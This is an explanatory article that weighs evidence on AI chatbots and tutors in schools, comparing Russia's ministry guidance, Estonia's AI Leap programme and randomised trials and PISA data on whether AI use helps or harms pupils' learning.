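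The industry has a commercial interest in AI but also recognises the risks. Large Russian technology companies founded the organisation Digital Economy, whose 2026 report, *Сценарии влияния ИИ на образование*, opens with the question of how AI affects pupils' critical thinking, creativity, motivation and independence. Nemkin and half the surveyed teachers worry about the same things.

Governments that favour adoption usually add an economic argument. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that her country's competitiveness depends on how well it prepares young people for the age of AI (Euronews, 2025). President Alar Karis, who started the national AI programme for schools, expects it to make learning "smarter and more personalised" (Education Estonia, *Estonia launches AI Leap 2025 to transform education*).

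### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme, AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian), takes its name from Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. In its first year, 2025/26, AI Leap covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. These figures come from *AI Leap*, a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with the help of AI.

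Those pupils are mostly 16 to 18 years old. Estonia is the obvious example of wide adoption, and New York of restriction. Someone could consistently support both policies, because New York's ban stops at grade 8 and Estonia's programme started at grade 10.

Estonian teachers started before their pupils. ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?* reported that more than 120 schools had signed up for basic workshops on what AI is, to be held before the main training in August 2025. From that August, every upper secondary teacher could use the paid versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini free of charge. Schools set up groups in which teachers compared what worked in their subjects. Pupils got access only in late January 2026, partly because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December.

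Estonian pupils get an AI tutor based on ChatGPT, built by OpenAI with researchers at the University of Tartu. Ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about the Greek gods if a pupil asks for one, but the tutor first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as whether it helps pupils plan, notice their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. Developers continually test it against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short.

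Pupils can still open ordinary ChatGPT on their phones. Ivo Visak, the programme's head, told Eesti Elu that competing with the tools pupils use at home would be "a pointless effort". The early figures suggest he was right to be modest. By March 2026, about two months after the launch, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts. Just under half of them used the application each week, which is fewer than one in five of the 20,000 eligible pupils. Before the programme, between 64% and 90% of Estonian pupils were using commercial tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical.

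More of the teachers took part. By March, 71% had activated their accounts, up from 59% in December, and 3,523 used them every week. But 71% of 4,900 is only about 3,480, so practically everyone with an account would have had to use it weekly. More likely, the programme counted the two figures differently, perhaps by double-counting teachers who used both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Access also varied from school to school. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports on visits to five upper secondary schools between February and April and interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers. Its author, who had become sceptical after noticing more and more AI-written speeches at a school speaking competition in 2024, was most surprised by how much the schools differed. In some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools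 out of 154 are too few to show how common this was, but it happened even though Estonia is small and highly digital and had prepared its teachers for months.

The first year had a budget of €4 million, or about €160 for each pupil and teacher covered. The state paid half and private partners paid the rest. For the second year the programme has expanded to vocational schools and new grade 10 pupils. Euronews (2026) puts the total over two years at 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers. The original plan, in the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, added up to 58,000 pupils and 5,000 teachers.

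None of these numbers shows that pupils learned more. The University of Tartu is testing whether they did in a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs. Results are due in late 2026. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, so it matters how independent the two universities are. Including every school from the start was fair to pupils, but it makes the trial harder because no Estonian upper secondary school is left without the programme for comparison. Researchers can still compare versions of the application or ways of using it.

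The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has separately analysed the programme's risks. According to AI Leap, the centre's analysis covers the software, school culture, human relationships and the role of technology companies. Supporters of the programme also share some of Kravtsov's concerns. Kairit Tammets, an Estonian education researcher, warns in Education Estonia's *To change how students think, start with the teachers* that pupils without strong thinking skills may use AI superficially or copy its answers.

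### Doubts about the ministry's version

People who accept supervised AI use can still doubt whether the Russian ministry is handling it well, partly because of pupils' workload. In VTsIOM's *Учитель и репетитор*, parents tend to consider the workload about right in primary school but excessive in the upper grades. They partly blame private tutoring, which many families pay for because they doubt that the school can prepare their child for university. The new course on AI and information security adds an hour a week in those same grades. Although the course is extracurricular, it takes up an hour that a pupil in grade 11 might prefer to spend preparing for the state exam.

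Teachers have to find time as well. The ministry responds that AI should reduce their workload, and there is some evidence for this. Fesler and colleagues found that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time on planning, without a fall in lesson quality. However, the guidance expects every teacher to decide when pupils may use AI, which adds work even for teachers who don't use it themselves and so save no time. Only a fifth of the Lednev Institute's teachers use AI regularly.

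The ministry lets teachers permit AI from grade 5, when most children are about 11. Kopytova notes that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, proposed a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in class in 2023, but she does not criticise the ministry's lower limit. She says that scientists have not agreed on the right age and that children differ, although at her own school she has found pupils ready to take responsibility in project work from 13.

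HSE's academic supervisor wants methods with proven effectiveness, but the ministry is introducing its course everywhere after a trial of about eight weeks. Estonia also went nationwide before it had results, but it planned a randomised trial from the start. Russia's pilot in 1,000 schools could provide similar evidence only if the ministry had chosen the schools at random and also tested pupils in other schools.

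### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom a 14-year-old should have, but much of it is about facts that researchers are still collecting. The November update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 strong studies of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. In England, three more randomised trials with secondary school pupils will run in spring and summer 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*.

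Four factual questions divide supporters of restriction, wide adoption and the ministry's policy:

- Does unsupervised use of AI lower what pupils learn? Kravtsov and supporters of restriction think so, while Kokarev expects chatbots to turn out much like calculators.
- Does AI help pupils who struggle? If it does, a ban would hurt the children who most need help.
- Can a ministry control how pupils use AI, given that they do much of their schoolwork at home?
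- Is a state-approved Russian model a better tool for schools than the foreign chatbots that pupils can already use? Estonia adapted an American one, while Kravtsov's ministry wants a Russian one.

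## Does unsupervised AI use lower what pupils learn?

Pupils who let a chatbot do their practice for them tend to learn less, according to the best experiments so far. Kravtsov is therefore probably right about children who copy their homework from a chatbot. The evidence is much weaker for his larger claims that the quality of education is falling in countries that do not regulate AI and that uncontrolled use degrades the school system.

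### How many Russian pupils use AI

About 79% of Russian pupils in grades 6 to 11 use AI, and 60% use it at least once a week. These figures come from a Higher School of Economics study summarised in Sostav's *Нейросети стали частью школьной жизни* (2026). Pupils most often ask AI to explain difficult topics simply or to find information for lessons.

Researchers at the university had given slightly different figures over the summer. In July, *«Как ПДД»* (Никонорова, 2026) reported 68% for grades 6 and 7 and 90% for the oldest pupils. In August, the HSE analyst Daria Saprykina gave 79% for grades 6 to 9, according to RT's *Аналитик Сапрыкина* (2026), but the October accounts give 79% for grades 6 to 11. The October version seems more likely to be correct, because 79% is halfway between the figures for the youngest and oldest pupils. Saprykina also said that the data describe the end of the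 last school year. The ministry had not issued its guidance by then, so the study cannot show whether the guidance has changed anything.

Sostav does not report how many pupils took part or how the researchers chose them, but other figures are close. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in June that about 80% of pupils regularly use AI in their studies, according to Ведомости's *Шадаев* (2026). The olympiad association's survey of 600 teenagers found that 78% use it. "About four in five" is probably a fair estimate for older children.

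It is much harder to tell how many pupils copy from AI. The ministry allows them to ask it for a simpler explanation with a teacher's consent, so they have an obvious reason to tell researchers they use it that way. The researchers think real use may be higher than they measured because some teenagers hide it to avoid suspicion of cheating, according to RuNews24.ru. Говорит Москва's *Исследование* reports that in a poll by the financial marketplace Finuslugi, half of the parents had caught a child hiding the use of AI for homework at least once.

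The published HSE results concern pupils' habits and how well they judge AI's output. About 80% of pupils have come across mistakes in its answers, yet about a quarter do not check its facts or working. Most are poor at recognising texts written by AI, a finding in the headline of Ведомости's *НИУ ВШЭ* (2026). Recognising AI texts matters for spotting fakes, but it is a different skill from spotting errors, since an AI text can be accurate. None of these results shows whether pupils who use AI know less history or algebra than they would have without it.

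### How a finished answer gets in the way

Practice works partly because it takes effort. A pupil who recalls a rule and applies it will find it easier to recall next time, while reading someone else's solution has a weaker effect. The psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found a similar effect in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). Students read a short passage, then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered 81% of the ideas, against 75% for those who had practised recalling it. A week later, the students who had reread it remembered only 42%, against 56% for the others.

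Homework problems work in much the same way. Suppose a pupil has to find the average speed of a cyclist who rides to a village at 10 km/h and returns by the same road at 15 km/h. Many pupils will guess 12.5 km/h, halfway between the two speeds.

An ordinary chatbot replies that the average is 12 km/h and adds a few lines of working. The pupil copies them and gets full marks. She never wrote down 12.5, so neither she nor her teacher finds out that she would have made the mistake.

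An AI tutor would first ask for her answer. When she offers 12.5, the tutor suggests imagining that the village is 30 km away and working out how long each journey takes. The ride there takes three hours and the ride back takes two, so the cyclist covers 60 km in five hours, which is 12 km/h. She can then see that the slower speed counts for more because the cyclist spends longer at it. The tutor then gives her a similar problem with speeds of 20 and 30 km/h, to see whether she can get 24 without help.

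A week later the class has a test, with a question about a pump that fills the first half of a tank at 20 litres a minute and the second half at 30. The question takes the same reasoning as the bicycle problem. A pupil who worked through the hints has a fair chance of applying that reasoning, but a pupil who copied has seen only the answer to the earlier problem.

Copying also misleads the teacher, which can reduce what other pupils learn, even those who never use AI. Suppose 12 pupils in a class of 30 understand the topic and 18 do not. If 12 of those 18 copy from a chatbot, the teacher sees 24 correct answers and sensibly moves on. The other six, who tried and failed, miss the extra lesson they needed.

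However, beginners often learn well from studying complete solutions, which is why textbooks print them. A pupil who reads the chatbot's working, covers it up and solves the problem again may learn more than one who spends twenty minutes stuck. The harm depends on how pupils use chatbots, and researchers need experiments to find that out.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils in three grades at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam on it without notes or AI.

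The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during the practice. The first, GPT Base, was a chat window much like ChatGPT, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine. The second, GPT Tutor, used the same model, GPT-4, but guided pupils with hints. Teachers helped prepare it, and for each problem it had the correct solution and advice on common mistakes. The third group, the control, had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

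| Help during practice | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (ordinary chatbot) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | about the same |

These figures are percentages of the control group's average rather than marks out of 100. If the control group had averaged 50 marks in the exam, a 17% reduction would mean an average of 41.5 for the pupils given the ordinary chatbot.

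Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored well above the control group in practice but did worse than it once they had to work alone, so the practice scores would have misled a teacher. Bastani and colleagues say these pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The pupils did not notice the problem. PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed. A conscientious child could therefore use a chatbot every evening and wrongly believe that it was helping.

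The hints in GPT Tutor removed almost all the harm. Pupils at this school who had GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam. Trials of AI tutors with weaker pupils need to be considered separately.

This is the strongest evidence for Kravtsov's view of copying, because classes were randomly assigned to get the chatbot. The trial also tested something close to what he means by uncontrolled use, since nobody directed how pupils used GPT Base, though a teacher was in the room.

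The trial was limited to one subject in one school and a few sessions with the chatbot. Over a year, pupils might learn to use it better or fall further behind. The two chatbots also differed in more than one way, since only GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. GPT Base got only about half the problems right, and PsyPost reports that pupils blindly copied its flawed answers. Some of the 17% gap may therefore come from practising wrong methods, and some from not thinking.

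GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than three and a half years before Kravtsov's interview, and current chatbots rarely get ordinary school mathematics wrong. Pupils who copy from them will pick up fewer false methods, which helps learning, but will also have less reason to check the answers, which harms it. Repeating the trial with a current model would show which effect is stronger.

### Essays, brain recordings and persistence

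Essays are harder to study than mathematics because they have no single right answer. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues published *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which newspapers widely reported as proof that chatbots make people stupid. The researchers asked 54 adults from Boston-area universities to write short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. All wore electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

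Kosmyna and colleagues found that activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked in people who wrote essays unaided and least closely linked in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with only 2 of the 18 people in each of the other groups.

The second result is easier to interpret than the first. People remember little of a text they did not write, and a pupil who cannot quote her essay on *Taras Bulba* has probably not thought much about it either. Weaker links on an EEG show that people did less of some kinds of mental work during the task, but they are not evidence of damage. Multiplying with a calculator would presumably also produce less activity than multiplying by hand.

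The researchers tried to find out whether the effect lasted by swapping the groups in a fourth session. People who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided could use it. The former ChatGPT users still had weaker links than people who had practised unaided. But only 18 people came back, nine for each direction of the swap. With groups of nine, chance typically shifts the difference between two averages by almost half a standard deviation, so a study of this size can reliably detect only very large effects. The study also did not test whether anyone became a worse writer. The participants were university students and graduates using the ChatGPT of 2024 and early 2025, and any harm may be greater for a 12-year-old who is still learning to build a paragraph.

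Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin later tested skills directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The research came out of Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers and so had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

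Within the assisted group, people who asked the AI for explanations did much better in the quiz than people who had it write their code. That fits Kravtsov's distinction between help and finished answers. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. Random assignment supports the comparison between the two main groups, but not the comparison within the assisted group.

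*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026) is relevant to Nemkin's fear that children will lose persistence. In its experiments, more than 1,200 people did tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after only about ten minutes did worse than those who had never had it, and they were more likely to give up. Ten minutes is too short to change anyone's character, so the effect might just be irritation at losing a convenient tool, and it could fade by the next morning. A study that followed schoolchildren for a year could distinguish temporary irritation from a lasting loss of persistence.

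Reviews that average many experiments often make AI look much better. *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (Deng et al., 2025) combined 69 experiments and found that ChatGPT improved academic performance on average. If some of those experiments let students use the chatbot during the final task, the average mixes what students know with what the software can do, which can hide the difference the Turkish trial found. Teachers also ran many of the experiments as planned lessons, so the results are a poor guide to what children learn when they use AI unsupervised.

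Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed existing research and concluded that chatbots can improve pupils' performance on tasks without necessarily improving their learning, according to GovTech's *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less*. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* covers the same problem, and its overview chapter, *Exploring effective uses of generative artificial intelligence in education*, notes that pupils use this technology with or without their teachers' approval. These are reviews of other people's research, so they support the distinction between performance and learning but add no new measurement of the harm.

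AI might help pupils learn by motivating them. Researchers at two Chinese universities concluded that AI improves students' results by increasing their interest in their studies, according to Аргументы и Факты's *Учёные выяснили, как нейросети влияют на успеваемость* (2026). A bored pupil who starts asking a chatbot about black holes may learn some physics. But the researchers studied university students, who have chosen their subjects, and a school pupil who wants to finish her percentages homework by eight o'clock has a different motive.

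### What PISA found about pupils who use AI

The largest body of data on schoolchildren comes from the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. In 2025, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part and answered questions about how they use AI.

Pupils who never or almost never have AI draft their written assignments scored an average of 509 in science, while those who do so almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). PISA's designers originally set the scale's standard deviation at about 100 points, so this 28-point gap is an effect size of roughly −0.28. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who use AI to summarise texts, write drafts or do research score about 20 points lower than pupils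 who do not, equivalent to about a year of schooling.

By contrast, pupils who use AI every week to help them learn more generally score about as well as those who never do. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that frequent users whose schools taught them to judge the quality of AI's answers score slightly higher than pupils who rarely or never use it. But pupils from better-off families are more likely to get such teaching, so family background may explain part of the difference.

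Delegating work to AI goes with low scores and asking it for help does not, which fits Kravtsov's view but doesn't show that delegating causes the low scores. Pupils who find writing difficult have more reason to let a chatbot do it, and they would probably have scored below average without chatbots. If missed practice were the whole explanation, the damage should also appear mainly in writing, yet drafting essays with AI goes with a large gap in science.

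A rough calculation also suggests that much of the gap existed before these pupils started using AI. About one in five pupils in OECD countries uses AI for schoolwork almost every day. If this had lowered each of their science scores by 28 points, the OECD average would have fallen by 5.6 points, even if AI had done no harm to anyone else. It actually fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025. Something else could have raised scores in the meantime, but that seems less likely.

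The PISA comparison between pupils is therefore weaker evidence than the Turkish trial, despite having hundreds of times as many participants. A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't correct for pupils choosing their own habits. Still, the two agree in direction. The trial shows that an ordinary chatbot can reduce learning, and in PISA the pupils who delegate most to AI are also, for whatever reason, among the lowest scorers.

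### Does quality fall where governments do not regulate AI?

On 20 November Kravtsov said "we see" that the quality of education is falling in countries that do not regulate AI. Верпета quotes the remark in full, and he names no country in it. He also doesn't define regulation, which could mean a law, an age limit or advice to teachers.

The OECD averages in reading and mathematics are the lowest PISA has recorded, according to OECD (2026). The 28-point fall in reading since 2015, which Kopytova pointed to, amounts to about a year and a half of learning. Mathematics fell by 22 points over the same period.

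The timing gives Kravtsov's claim some support. ChatGPT appeared after pupils had taken the 2022 PISA tests, so the change from 2022 to 2025 covers the first years of chatbots. Reading scores fell by 14 points in that period, according to the country tables in *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), and the OECD puts the fall since 2018 at 25 points. By subtraction, scores fell by about 3 points from 2015 to 2018 and 11 points from 2018 to 2022. The annual loss therefore rose from about one point to nearly three, and then to almost five.

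But about half of the fall came before any pupil could have used ChatGPT. Andreas Schleicher, who heads PISA, told K-12 Dive that the decline started long before the COVID-19 pandemic, which people also blame. He thinks several causes combined. Screens may be displacing time children once spent on longer reading, fewer children read for pleasure, and their attitude to school has changed since the pandemic, with more absence in many countries. Several of these trends continued after 2022, while chatbots were spreading, so an average for the whole OECD cannot separate their effects from those of chatbots.

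"Hasty reading", in which pupils answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Children used to instant answers from a chatbot might well read like that, but so might children who have spent years scrolling through short videos.

Differences between countries are more informative, since pupils in most of them could use much the same chatbots. The changes since 2022, in points, are very uneven:

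| Country | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | +16 | +8 | +18 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | −1 | +12 |
| United States | −14 | −2 | +2 |
| Estonia | −12 | −2 | +1 |
| Denmark | −29 | −19 | −16 |
| Latvia | −45 | −23 | −25 |
| OECD average | −14 | −9 | −3 |

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had a national law limiting pupils' use of chatbots when their pupils took the test. British scores held steady in two subjects and rose in the third. American pupils lost as much in reading as the OECD average and did better than the average in the other two subjects, although the OECD advises caution with the American figures because the sample did not meet one of its standards. If Kravtsov meant only that quality has fallen in some countries where governments leave AI alone, he is right, but it has fallen in most countries of every kind. The United Kingdom is a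 counterexample to the broader claim that quality falls wherever governments leave AI alone.

National scores are weak evidence of how chatbots affect learning. Türkiye's pupils improved in every subject over the same period in which Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot harmed learning in a Turkish school. Better teaching, a new curriculum or changes in which children attend school could easily outweigh the damage from AI. Such factors could also lower a country's scores even if AI helped its pupils learn. Estonia's pupils took the test before the AI Leap programme began, so the programme cannot have caused their 12-point drop in reading.

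PISA does include some evidence about rules, though it concerns devices in general. Schools that ban mobile phones or set guidelines for devices tend to have less distraction in science lessons. But in most countries their pupils score about the same in science as pupils at other schools, or lower. This may be because schools with worse problems are quicker to adopt bans.

A fair test of Kravtsov's claim would start by listing which countries regulate pupils' use of AI, what their rules require and when the rules took effect. Researchers would then check whether the trend in scores changed after that date, compared with similar countries that had no rules. PISA 2025 came too early for much of this, since few governments had done more than issue guidance by then. Comparing regions or cities within one country would work better because they share an exam system and much of their culture. New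 York City's ban in the lower grades may eventually allow such a comparison.

None of these figures describes Russian pupils. Russia last took part in PISA in 2018 and does not appear in the 2025 results, so Kravtsov cannot use them to compare Russian schools with those abroad.

### What "degradation of the system" would require

Kravtsov's strongest claim was that uncontrolled use of AI leads to the degradation of the education system. That would take more than many pupils each learning a little less. If grade 8 pupils fall behind in algebra and their teachers notice, the class can spend another month on it. The system is in deeper trouble when teachers can no longer tell that pupils have fallen behind, or when the damage spreads to children who do their own work.

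The class with 24 correct answers shows how that could happen. The teacher moves on too early, and the next topic depends on the last, so more pupils need the chatbot for the next piece of homework. The following year's teacher inherits a class with good marks but poor algebra. Employers and colleges that rely on school marks then know less about what school-leavers can do. Each step is plausible, but the experiments test only the first, that pupils learn less when they practise with AI.

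Schools can also interrupt this sequence. Teachers may notice when a pupil with a perfect exercise book can't answer at the blackboard, and give more weight to work they can watch. They may also give up on homework. Pupils in OECD countries now report about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11% less than in 2022. AI may be helping them finish faster, or teachers may be setting less because they no longer trust the work pupils hand in. If teachers are setting less, pupils who never copied would lose practice too.

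Russia can look for this kind of damage by comparing school marks with results in the supervised state exams. If copying has made the marks less meaningful, the gap between the two should have widened since 2022, and most in subjects where teachers rely heavily on homework. Average exam scores alone would be a poor guide because the questions change every year and more pupils now leave for vocational colleges after grade 9. If the weaker pupils are the ones who leave, the average in the final exam could rise even if schools got worse.

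Examiners could avoid the first problem by reusing some questions from before 2022, and the second by comparing pupils with similar grade 9 results.

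## Does AI help pupils who struggle?

Some pupils who are behind learn more with AI. In most of the trials that show this, a teacher or tutor ran the session. There is less evidence that AI helps these pupils catch up. In two school programmes in Africa, the stronger pupils gained more. A two-year American trial with pupils much like those Kravtsov described found a small benefit, which may have had little to do with AI.

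### From a wrong answer to the next exercise

Kravtsov suggested giving these pupils tasks at different levels and showing them the same material in several forms, some interactive. Suppose a grade 6 pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. An AI tutor first has to find the gap in her knowledge. That is easy here because she has made the very common mistake of adding the top and bottom numbers separately. If she had written 4/6, the tutor would need to see her working.

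The platform around the AI can do much of this diagnosis. In a trial on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, the AI received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that probably caused it (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). A pupil who pastes a sum into an ordinary chatbot gives it much less information.

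The tutor then gives a hint, which might be to ask whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. It is less, so the pupil has added something to a half and ended up with a smaller number. If that puzzles her, the tutor can show a bar of six squares, in which a half is three squares and a third is two. The bar is what Kravtsov means by another form of the same material.

The tutor then has to choose an exercise that she can nearly do. Going straight to 5/6 + 3/8 would probably be too hard, while 1/2 + 1/4 lets her practise the same idea with easier numbers. A trial in Taiwan tested this step on its own. Every student on a Python course had the same AI tutor, but the software adapted the order of exercises to some students and gave others a fixed order from easy to hard. According to The Hechinger Report, beginners gained more from the adapted order than students who already knew some Python, and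 students from less elite schools also seemed to benefit more. However, all the students had volunteered for the course and many were highly motivated. It is unclear whether the tutor would work as well for less motivated students who are behind, as the Star-Telegram's version of the article points out.

Finally, the tutor has to decide when the pupil has learned the topic. A common rule is three correct answers in a row, which is easier to pass by luck than it looks. A pupil who gets each question right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting the first three right, but about an even chance of getting three in a row within ten questions.

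*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule and AI help separately with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee during one class period of mathematics practice. The rule made pupils 29 percentage points more likely to get three answers right in a row, but on its own it did not clearly improve their scores on a test a week later. Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake.

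A week later, pupils who had both the rule and the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised than pupils who had only the rule. The gain is small and could be due to chance. But both groups used the same platform, so the comparison isolates the AI's effect, which few other trials do. Whole classes took part, so the result applies more to ordinary pupils than to struggling ones.

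### What a gain of 0.3 means in a class

A pupil at the 16th percentile scores higher than 16% of her year group. If scores follow a bell curve, she is one standard deviation below the average. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would raise her to 0.7 below the average, at about the 24th percentile. On a test with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 15, her score would rise from 45 to 49.5.

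In a typical class of 30, she would go from being ahead of about five pupils to being ahead of about seven. That is a useful gain for a few weeks' work, but her teacher would still count her among the pupils who need help.

This assumes that her classmates stay where they are. If everybody gains 0.3, she knows more mathematics but is still ahead of only the same five pupils. If the stronger pupils gain more than she does, she falls further behind the class even though she learns more than she would have without AI. An average result can therefore look good even when AI widens the gap that Kravtsov wants it to close.

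### Teacher-led sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The World Bank ran one of the first large school trials of AI in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). The researchers invited pupils of about 15 at nine state schools to join an after-school English programme, then drew lots among the volunteers. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them an opening prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked round the room to keep the pairs on task.

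The winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the volunteers who did not win. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The World Bank's headline figure of 0.31 is less useful because it includes scores on questions about AI and computers, which the control group had little chance to learn about.

Pupils at every level gained, but those with better marks beforehand and those from better-off families gained more. De Simone and colleagues suggest that some of the poorer children had hardly used a computer before. Pupils with lower marks got less from the sessions and also tended to come to fewer of them.

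Among the lottery winners, 36% missed the final test, as did 50% of the other pupils. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to AI, although the researchers still found the effect when they checked for this. The lottery winners also got up to 18 hours of supervised practice, while the control group got no extra lessons. The same teachers might have achieved a good deal in those hours with a textbook.

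A trial in Sierra Leone avoided that last problem by using normal lesson time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the classes spent about half their lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, set pairs of pupils to work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the other classes had the same one-day training but taught as usual.

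Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations on average (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49). Those who started ahead gained more, with the effect growing by about 0.2 for each extra standard deviation in starting score. If that pattern is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06, which would take her from the 16th percentile to the 17th.

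Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. It also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the finding about weaker pupils. The LearnLM Team writes that new educational technology often widens gaps in achievement, and suspects that low motivation and weak reading and computer skills held some pupils back. Reading matters even in a mathematics lesson, because pupils have to read each hint before they can use it.

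### Tutors who work with AI

Tutors supervised the AI much more closely in the British trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a hint that Eedi had written in advance and others got an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote all the messages. In the others Google's AI drafted each message, and a tutor approved, changed or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

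| Help after a mistake | Right at the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI, with a tutor checking every message | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning because the next topic required pupils to use what they had learned without help, whereas at the second attempt they saw the same question again straight after being helped. The AI led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 in the AI's.

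Tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's messages unchanged, and later found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. One tutor said pupils sometimes "lost complete interest in the question". A child who already dislikes mathematics may benefit more from a tutor who knows when to stop than from one who is always correct.

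These results are averages for everyone who made a mistake, so they do not show whether low achievers gained more than others. Eedi's *Launched* announces a much larger second trial, lasting 12 weeks, with 1,525 pupils at ten schools.

*Tutor CoPilot*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, reports an earlier American trial with 783 online tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 who had all scored below the expected level in mathematics. Half of the tutors, assigned at random, could press a button for AI suggestions on how to respond to a pupil's mistake, but the pupils never used the AI themselves.

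Pupils passed a short end-of-session test in 66% of sessions with these tutors, compared with 62% of other sessions. The improvement was greatest with the tutors the company had rated lowest, from 56% to 65%. The AI seems to have helped mainly by improving weak tutoring. A village school where a geography teacher also covers mathematics might therefore gain more from such a tool than a leading Moscow lyceum.

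Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in end-of-year mathematics scores. The trial was a poor test of whether the tool raises those scores, because it lasted two months and pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool.

### When pupils have to ask for help

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial with the pupils who most closely match those Kravtsov has in mind. They attended 18 middle schools in Tennessee and were behind in mathematics, so they already had daily catch-up sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. For two school years, randomly selected grades spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website that gave each pupil exercises at their level. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. The other grades had their usual catch-up lessons, many of which also used software.

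The Khan Academy groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. The estimate for a pupil who took part throughout the second year is 0.14, enough to move her from the 16th percentile to about the 20th. De Simone and colleagues had projected gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of the Nigerian programme, assuming that every session would help as much as the earlier ones. The Tennessee programme was different, but its results make that projection look very optimistic.

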